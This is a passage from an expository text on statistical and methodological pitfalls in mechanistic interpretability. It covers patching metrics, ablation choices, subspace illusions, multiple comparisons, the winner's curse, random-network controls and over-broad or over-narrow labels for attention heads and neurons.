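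Measuring changes in probability can miss negative heads, which work against the original answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. When the corrupted prompt had "Mary" in place of the second "John", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 drop required for detection. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, the original answer had a probability of 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative heads. The logit difference has no such floor and still detected both.

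The metric can also change where in the sentence an effect appears to be concentrated. In the factual recall experiments with replaced subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the ratio of MLP effects at the subject's last token to those at its middle tokens was 4.33 with probability but 1.22 with the logit difference. Using probability would therefore seem to give much stronger support to the idea that the model retrieves facts at the subject's last token.

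The measured effect of restoring an activation also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In ordinary runs, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserved this pattern, with the roles of the names exchanged. Adding random noise to the second "John" instead split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads' clean activations, which recovered the full logit difference after replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it after noise. The restored activations were the same in both experiments, so the lower figure reflects damage elsewhere in the model and would be a poor measure of what these heads usually contribute.

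Even the choice of which name to replace affects which heads are found. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers when the effect was measured by logit difference, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" to random names revealed all three.

### How the type of ablation changes the result

Ablation results also depend on what replaces the activation. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, while replacing it with its average over a set of prompts removes only what varies among those prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the two methods measure different things in indirect object identification. Zero ablation can detect the components that make the model output a name at all. Averaging over prompts that all call for a name preserves that information, so it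 mainly detects the components that affect which name the model chooses.

Zero ablation and patching from another input can give opposite results, as in a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears essential. Patching from another input leaves the information unchanged, so the connection appears unnecessary. Both results are correct. Even when the exact program is known, which connections belong to the circuit depends on whether the researcher counts working out the position as part of the task.

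Earlier researchers had used this network to compare three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods relied on patching from other inputs, but the researchers judged them against the connections required under zero ablation, and none recovered this supposedly correct circuit in full. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and judged them against the circuit required under patching, all three recovered it perfectly.

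They also re-examined the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had tested it by replacing the heads outside the circuit with their average activations and measuring how much of the model's logit difference remained:

score = LD(circuit) / LD(full model) × 100 per cent

The original score was 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

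| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

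Some versions scored above 100 per cent and others scored below zero. A score above 100 means the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100.

The order of averaging can change the score considerably. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Computing the percentages first gives 75 and 200, which average to 138 per cent. If the full model is nearly undecided on a prompt, that prompt's percentage can be large enough to dominate the second calculation. This probably explains some of the scores in the tens of thousands of per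 cent that Miller and colleagues found for individual prompts.

The circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts, and the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points. The average can therefore be near 100 because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

These scores measure how complete a circuit is, so they don't directly refute the label of any one head. For example, the evidence that the name movers copy names includes separate tests of what they write. But the scores weaken the argument that because the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the behaviour, its account of the heads is about right. Miller and colleagues suggest that with a different test, the original researchers might have included different connections and so proposed a different algorithm.

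### Swapping only part of an activation

Some researchers copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, as Wong and colleagues did with multiple-choice letters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that such a swap can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a network that copies a number *x*. The network has three hidden units:

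- *h*₁ equals *x* but has no effect on the output;
- *h*₂ is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed;
- *h*₃ equals *x* and carries it to the output.

The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which is always *x*. Suppose a researcher takes the activation along the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a run with *x* = 5 and swaps it into a run with *x* = 1. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and by 0 in *h*₂. Because the direction is diagonal, the swap adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped *h*₃. The difference in *h*₁, which doesn't affect the output, has activated *h*₂, which is normally 0.

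An MLP layer's hidden activations can change in many ways without affecting its output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden activations have no effect on that vector.

Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to search GPT-2 small for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the relevant later computation and repeated the swap. In the table, a decrease of more than 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the swap.

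| Swapped part | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

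Swapping the activation along the MLP direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference for the right name. If the layer normally supplied information about position, swapping the whole activation should have reduced that preference. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap along a direction found by searching is poor evidence that the layer normally provides the information. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same tests.

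### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can make even a faithful direction look illusory. In the three-unit network, *h*₃ carries the input's value to the output, but part of its direction lies among the combinations of units that don't affect the output. When they remove that part, a swap from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

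This figure depends on whether the test stretches the shortened direction back to length 1, the standard length for such a swap. Wu and colleagues leave it at about 0.45. If they had stretched it, the output would have reached 5 and *h*₃ would have passed the test, but so would the diagonal direction. Without stretching, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as *h*₃. The test therefore can't identify the illusory direction in this network, with or without stretching. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the division of roles in the example artificial, because rotating the hidden units can make the two directions trade places. They argue that the same rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of different components.

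Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction was never an important finding, since it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They point out that the logit difference can decrease by a large percentage when nothing important has happened. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half.

Most of these prompts don't resemble that example. The model usually favours the right name by more than 30 to 1, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7 per cent would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Counting changed answers is also a strict test for one component among several that share a task. When Wu and colleagues searched the output of each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head changed 0 per cent of the answers in the intended way, including the two S-inhibition heads. The attention output of the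 whole layer reached about 48 per cent. By the standard they apply to the MLP, the S-inhibition heads would carry nothing relevant either.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment. Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in factual recall, where they searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only force the answer it was trained to produce, and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its tests used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

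Wu and colleagues would describe a confirmed case as a discovery about the model's latent causal structure and reject the word "illusion". This is partly a disagreement about what an explanation is for. A direction that can change the answer shows something about what the network can do, but the second premise concerns what a component contributes in an ordinary run. A normally inactive route is misleading about that contribution, whether or not it is called an illusion. The results for the whole MLP and for random weights are better evidence of such a route than the removal test that Wu and colleagues criticise.

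## How the choice of examples and components biases the result

The third premise is that the reported examples and components are representative of those the researcher could have tested. Suppose a researcher patches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 singular-plural pairs, then publishes a plot of only the head with the largest effect, on five of the pairs, captioned "subject number head". The researcher may have left out pairs on which the swap did nothing, and may have chosen the label after seeing which pairs worked. Choosing the head, pairs or label this way can make the head look more important, or the label more accurate, than it is, even if every number in the plot is correct.

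The choice of prompts can bias the result by itself. If a head's effects on 100 prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the five largest will average about 2. Those five examples would look like strong evidence that the head has an effect, even though its average effect is zero. Some filters are reasonable, such as keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly. But the claim then covers only those prompts, and readers need to know how many the researcher dropped.

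### Testing 144 heads at once

A test at the 5 per cent level flags a component with no effect 5 per cent of the time. If none of the 144 heads had an effect, testing them all would still flag 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9 per cent.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems.

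The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads, each head needs a p-value below 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies it to 18 tests (three kinds of intervention on each of six models), and 14 remain significant.

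A correction for multiple comparisons only accounts for the tests that a researcher includes in it. Someone who tries four sets of prompts and three metrics on each of 144 heads has run 144 × 4 × 3 = 1,728 tests, even if the paper describes only 144.

### Why the largest effect tends to shrink

Even when the top head matters, its measured effect is probably too large. A measured effect is the true effect plus noise from the particular prompts. The head that ranks first out of 144 is likely to have both a large true effect and noise that raised its measurement, and the noise will be different on new prompts. If no head had any effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the top head's measured effect would still average about 0.26, but the same head would average 0 on new prompts.

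If the true effects and the noise both follow bell curves, the expected result on new data is:

expected effect = μ + [V / (V + N)] × (measured effect − μ)

Here μ is the average effect of all heads, V is the variance of their true effects, and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose μ is 0, V is 0.01, and the variance of a head's effect between prompts is 1. With 100 prompts, N is 1/100 = 0.01, so a head that measured 0.4 should measure about 0.2 on new prompts. With 400 prompts, N is 0.0025, and the same head should measure about 0.32.

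Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures it in a different context, where a program repeatedly generates candidate solutions, scores them on a set of test items and decides which to keep. Compared with results on 300 held-out items, the winner's score overstated its improvement by an average of 10.8 points with 16 test items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Shrinking the scores by a formula removed most of the average bias, but the corrected scores for individual settings could still be several points too high or too low.

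Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another. If they don't, they can at least say how they chose the heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) picks the head in each of three models that changes the answer most when replaced, and warns that these heads' large effects are therefore "selection-conditioned".

### Five heads selected on a copying task

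Huang took these precautions with GPT-2 small. Each prompt in the copying task had four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, as in "river table green music. river table green". The correct next word is the fourth, "music". Huang generated 200 prompts and split them into a discovery set and a held-out set of 100 each before measuring any heads.

On the discovery set, Huang set each head's output to zero in turn and selected the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word. Four were in the first two layers and one was in the last. Huang then measured the same heads on the held-out prompts and compared them with 1,000 random draws of five heads from anywhere in the model and 1,000 draws from the same layers as the selected heads, excluding those heads. The same-layer control matters because removing almost any head from the first layers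 might do unusual damage.

Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, and used simple sums as a second task to test specificity. The table gives average drops in log-probability in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Held-out result | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
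| Random heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus sums | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus sums | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A drop of 0.412 nats is substantial. GPT-2 small's average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 44 per cent, and removing one of the selected heads would typically lower this to about 29 per cent. None of the 1,000 draws in either control matched the selected heads. Huang computed the p-value as:

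p = (number of draws at least as large + 1) / (number of draws + 1)

This gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws can produce.

The selected heads' effects probably shrank very little. The paper doesn't report their average effect on the discovery set, but the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. The ratio V / (V + N) in the shrinkage formula is also the expected correlation between two equally large sets of measurements. A value this close to 1 suggests that the effects shrank by only a few per cent, though this is a rough guide because Huang's figure is a rank correlation.

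The evidence for specificity was much weaker. Removing the selected heads from GPT-2 small also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the 0.412-nat effect on copying. The difference between the tasks, 0.139 nats, had a p-value of 0.078 when compared with random heads. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The selected heads still clearly beat both controls on copying, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the difference was clear (p = 0.001).

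Calling the five heads in GPT-2 small "copying heads" would therefore go beyond the evidence, even though their effect on copying is real and held up on new data. The test of specificity is limited because it uses only one other task, which the model cannot do. Huang also notes that zero ablation may cause some of the damage.

### Errors that a held-out set can miss

Huang had started with existing code that was meant to remove one head but instead removed a little of every head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model places these side by side and multiplies all 768 by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication, but the code zeroed 64 numbers afterwards.

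The effects measured with the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. New prompts might not have exposed the mistake, since the code could remove the same wrong numbers each time and produce a stable ranking. Huang's corrected version includes tests that check whether the code changes only the intended head.

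The choice of metric can also mislead, and more data won't fix this. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of the sums. Accuracy on the sums was at a **floor**, so no ablation could lower it. If Huang had measured specificity by accuracy, no head would have seemed to affect sums, and any head that affected copying would have looked entirely specific to copying. Near a **ceiling**, accuracy can hide a large effect, as it would have in the Colosseum example if only the top answer had been recorded. Log-probability still changes in both cases, which is why Huang used it to choose the heads.

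### One random draw is not enough

A single set of random heads is a poor control because random sets can differ greatly. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They ranked its heads in 12 ways, all based on how strongly each head attended to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 heads from each ranking. They then forced each set of heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how much this changed the model's answer.

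Random sets of heads from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the selected heads with only one random set could have made them look much better or much worse than chance. Two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set. Kadir and Sonntag compared each of 12 selected sets with 20 random ones, and none of the selected sets was significantly better at steering the answer.

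The comparison was sensitive enough to detect some effects. A second test stopped the heads from attending to the image at all, and two of the selected sets then did more damage than any of the 250 random sets. The number of draws mattered here too. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for 12 sets. With 250 draws, it is 1/251, and multiplying by 12 gives 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

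*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem with heads selected because they seem to make image models follow misleading text in a picture. On easy and medium questions, disabling the selected heads and disabling random heads from the same layers gave results that differed by at most 5 correct answers out of 3,166. On hard questions, disabling the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers. The paper used only one random draw of heads per set of questions and does not claim that its selection was better overall.

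Kadir and Sonntag also found a kind of selection that testing on held-out data can't detect. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When Kadir and Sonntag changed which words' attention counted towards the score, typically only 49 heads stayed in the top 100. A researcher could confirm the list from either scoring rule on new data without learning that the other, equally reasonable rule would have replaced about half of it.

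### Comparing a trained network with a random one

Another control is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers. They gave it 300 film reviews and averaged its activations over each review. Several patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this better than chance.

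The untrained network had not learned about sentiment. The classifier plausibly picked up on words like "awful", because reviews with different words still produce different activations after a random transformation. The result is evidence about film reviews and the classifier, but not about what BERT learns in training.

Méloux and colleagues propose testing for this directly by applying the same method to many random versions of the network and calculating a p-value with the formula Huang used for random heads. They tried this with 20 random versions of BERT. For sentiment, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were significantly better. With 20 networks, a layer has to beat all of them to reach significance, because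 a single exception raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. The sentiment result may therefore partly reflect the small number of networks, especially since the later layers showed a growing advantage.

An earlier version of this test exposed problems with saliency maps for image models, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes experiments in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers randomised the model's weights. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked convincing because people also find edges important.

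Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call correcting such errors "a very low bar". Passing the test shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but not which label describes it. A head that tracks number and a head that responds to any change of noun form would both differ from a random head. The test is especially easy to pass with activation patching. An untrained model doesn't systematically prefer "are" after a plural noun, so swapping its activations has little effect on that preference, and almost any effect in a trained model will be larger. Randomising one component and leaving the rest trained is a harder test, and it cast doubt on the MLP direction in the indirect object task.

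### Averages that hide variation

A researcher can report every prompt and every head and still give a misleading summary. The following are invented effects of swapping one head's activation from a plural prompt into a singular one. A negative effect moves the answer from "is" towards "are".

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|
| The verb follows the subject directly | 60 | −1.5 |
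| A clause separates them | 30 | 0 |
| Another noun separates them | 10 | +1.0 |

The average is (60 × −1.5 + 30 × 0 + 10 × 1.0) / 100 = −0.8. The standard deviation is 0.9, so the standard error is 0.09 and the average is almost nine standard errors from zero. The swap has no effect on 30 per cent of the prompts and the opposite effect on another 10 per cent, but the average would make the claim "the head tracks the subject's number" seem well supported. Testing more prompts in the same proportions would only make the average more precise.

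*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short online note, describes two cases. In the first, a feature (a direction in a model's activations) seemed important for indirect object identification on average across all the sentences, but it was active only when the first name was repeated, as in "John and Mary … John", and not when the second was, as in "Mary and John … John". In the second, adding more of a steering vector smoothly increased the average effect on a set of questions about gun rights, but the vector pushed the answer the wrong way on a significant fraction of them.

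The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. It also warns that searching through many subsets until one explains the variance brings back the problem of multiple tests. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the subsets beforehand, for instance by listing the sentence structures in the table before running the swaps.

Such variation seems to be common. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies widely from one input to the next, even when they measured it exactly. Methods that build circuits from these effects inherit the variation and add to it, so small changes in the data can produce very different circuits.

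### Cherry-picking and the case for hand-picked examples

Leavitt and Morcos argue that much interpretability research relies too heavily on a few appealing examples. Researchers who inspect visualisations may unintentionally select the ones that fit their expectations, and may read a familiar concept into an ambiguous picture. They can also decide after seeing the results which data and comparisons count. If a researcher considers 20 possible labels for a head, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of fitting the results by accident, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

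One example is a neuron in a 2017 language model whose activation closely followed the sentiment of a text. It became a well-known case of a single neuron with a clear meaning. When other researchers removed it, the model's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. The neuron did respond to sentiment, but it mattered less for detecting sentiment than its striking behaviour had suggested.

Researchers can also bias the result by choosing which tasks to report. Someone who studies ten behaviours and publishes only the one with a tidy circuit gives readers a poor idea of how often the method works. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend testing on random samples or the full data and reporting the cases that failed (*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, 2026).

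Despite this criticism, researchers can still use hand-picked examples to come up with a label, because an unusually clear case may suggest one that no average would. Leavitt and Morcos themselves call intuition "an indispensable first step". How researchers arrived at the label no longer matters once they run a separate test that could show it to be wrong. If they choose one head beforehand and test it on new prompts at the 5 per cent level, the chance of a false positive is 5 per cent, however many heads they looked at earlier.

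**Exploratory** research looks for hypotheses, and **confirmatory** research tests them on new data. A confirmatory test needs a prediction specific enough to fail. "Some head will affect the choice between 'is' and 'are'" is almost certain to be true. A better prediction for the number head is that copying its activation from "these sheep" into "this sheep" will favour "are", while copying it from "The director" into "The manager" will change nothing.

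Some recent studies build the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis into their procedure. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which studies networks trained on fluid flows, labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc (from an analysis chosen after seeing the result). In two of its studies, the software blocked access to the test data until the researchers had recorded their hypotheses and decision rules. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes an early stage that ended before its planned patching experiment because the model hadn't met the required standard on the task.

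Such safeguards matter because experiments on models are easy to repeat. A researcher can rerun a "held-out" test with slightly different prompts until it succeeds, but then the data are no longer held out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose how many versions of their prompts they tried and which models they used during development. Clark's argument about sampling still applies to a properly held-out test set if its prompts come from the same template as the discovery set.

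### What researchers found by rerunning the code

Readers usually see only the paper, but selective choices may be visible only in the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns interpretability experiments and compares the results with the written claims. They tested it on 10 published projects by human researchers and 20 projects produced by AI research agents.

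The agent found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90 per cent of the projects. This figure makes the research look worse than it is, because a project failed an item if it failed in any of three runs, and the items included duplicated code as well as code that crashed. The replicated numbers differed from the originals by more than 5 per cent in 11 of the 30 projects, but the conclusions differed in only one project.

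Missing uncertainty estimates were a more widespread problem. Four of the ten human projects and all 20 of the AI-generated ones did not report adequate error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. One human project lacked the code for two of its published analyses, and another had a notebook file that wouldn't open. Ten human projects are too few to estimate how common such faults are in the field.

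Two of the AI-generated projects show why selection and controls need checking. In one, the code calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full data, so the selection made the result look slightly worse. In the other, the report presented a circuit as important for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

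## Whether a label holds beyond the prompts that produced it

The fourth premise is that the component does the same thing on other inputs, and that the label covers everything important the component does. A label is **too broad** if the component does what the label describes on only some of the inputs the label covers, as when a head tracks number only if the verb directly follows the subject. A label is **too narrow** if the component also does things the label leaves out. For example, a head labeled as tracking number might carry every grammatical property of the subject, not just number, or it might also do something unrelated, such as closing quotation marks.

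The usual way of naming heads can lead to both mistakes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) notes that researchers typically choose a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name the heads after the task or their behaviour on it. For example, earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 of the small language model Pythia-160M a previous token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this label on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. That is probably well above chance, since most tokens have many others before them, but the label still misdescribes what the head does most of the time.

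### One head with several jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads on ordinary text. The tool shows a head's attention patterns on many passages and estimates which features at two positions cause the head to attend from one to the other. Luger and colleagues used it on heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that already had labels.

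One was a "line width" head. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had studied how the model decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. For this task, the head attends from one line break to an earlier one and helps to compute the width of the line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it also does two other things:

- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
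- The model splits many long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

These could all be one behaviour, such as linking two ends of a unit. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they varied most. The line breaks, years and words formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because directions with a lot of variation need not affect the attention. Building three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original would be a more direct test, but nobody has yet done so for this head. On the present evidence, the label "line width" accurately describes what the head does on the task that produced the label, but it is too narrow to cover everything the head does.

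When Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a prompt, they found that the head's attention was strong only from 1000 to 1986. Attention patterns and features had both suggested a broader description, that the head links the halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. The 13 exceptions make up 1.3 per cent of that range. A researcher who tested 50 years at random would have missed all of them about half the time (0.987⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52).

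### A task as one case of something wider

A second head in the same model had the label "answer selection", because it finds the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its letter to the output. None of the passages where it attended most strongly contained such a question. By itself this is weak evidence against the label, since multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text. But the head did something similar in other passages, including code that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. It attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied that content forward.

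This time the plots showed one continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues also looked at which features the head treats alike. The feature for "correct answer" has little in common with the features for other kinds of relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them to nearly the same place. When they repeated this for the line width head's year behaviour, they found only other features about years.

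Their best guess is that the answer selection head has a single function, identifying what the text is about to mention again. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. Broader labels are often harder to test. A researcher can check whether a head "attends to the correct option" on a given question, but "attends to relevant content" will fit almost any passage if the researcher decides afterwards what was relevant.

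### Constructed sentences and ordinary text

Another head attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together.

Luger and colleagues tested the idea on 185 sentences that list five cities as all being in one country, when one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. Ranking the cities at random would give 20 per cent. The head's weights fit this result. Before the head acts, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar (average cosine similarity 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The head's query for a country and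 its keys for that country's cities have an average similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the strongest examples didn't involve places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They then found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian organisation to the word "a". The head was again linking a country to something that didn't belong to it, although this wasn't visible from the words alone.

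Even this example doesn't fit the pattern perfectly. With the other 51 African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median weight was 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia accounts for only part of the 0.87. The head also attended *from* the item that didn't fit, whereas in the constructed sentences it attended from the country *to* that item.

The constructed contrasts revealed a relation that browsing had only suggested, and the same method revealed the limit at 1986. But all 185 sentences list cities in the same form, so they can't show what the head does with people, or in text without an odd one out. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated part of what the head does with places. Without the ordinary text, it would have been easy to mistake the 98 per cent for a nearly complete description of the head.

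### From negative name movers to copy suppression

A label from the indirect object task has already been revised in this way. Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small negative name movers because they lower the score of the correct name. Other researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explained both behaviors as cases of one function.

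In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect object task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that score. In a repeated sequence, it does the same to whatever token the induction heads predict. Across several families of models, heads that suppressed more in the indirect object task also tended to suppress more in repeated sequences.

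To find out how much of head 10.7 this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a restricted version of it that could do little except copy suppression. At each position, it kept only the contributions from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, it kept only the part that lowers that token's own score. Average values replaced everything else. They ran this version on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and calculated:

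share explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(head removed)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those of an ordinary run. The share was 76.9 per cent overall, and 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head had the largest effect.

That is impressive for such a large and varied sample of text, but it doesn't mean the restricted head has 76.9 per cent of the original's strength. For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the logits, so an account that captured half of the head's effect on every logit would score 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. The account is also incomplete because the researchers don't understand well what the head's query responds to, which *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their summary of the work, gives as its main limitation.

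The new label also supports a prediction that "lowers the right name" doesn't. Disabling the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so a head that suppresses predictions should have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues disabled the three name movers and measured how much later components compensated. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation.

### Neurons that change meaning with the data

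In the indirect object task, the narrow label came from a narrow set of prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a similar problem with ordinary text. Researchers often label a neuron by looking for a shared theme in the sentences that activate it most. In BERT, a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex.

One cause of the illusion is that any collection covers only a small part of the sentences English allows. A collection of questions will produce themes about questions, and the same neuron can seem to represent something else in another collection. Another cause is the geometry of BERT's activations. The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, so a clear theme is poor evidence that a neuron or combination represents only that theme.

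Activation patching partly avoids this problem because it shows that a component affects the output, which a shared theme among sentences doesn't show. But a set of templates covers far less of English than an ordinary collection of text, so it gives no more reason to extend the label to other text.

### Testing the same components on other constructions

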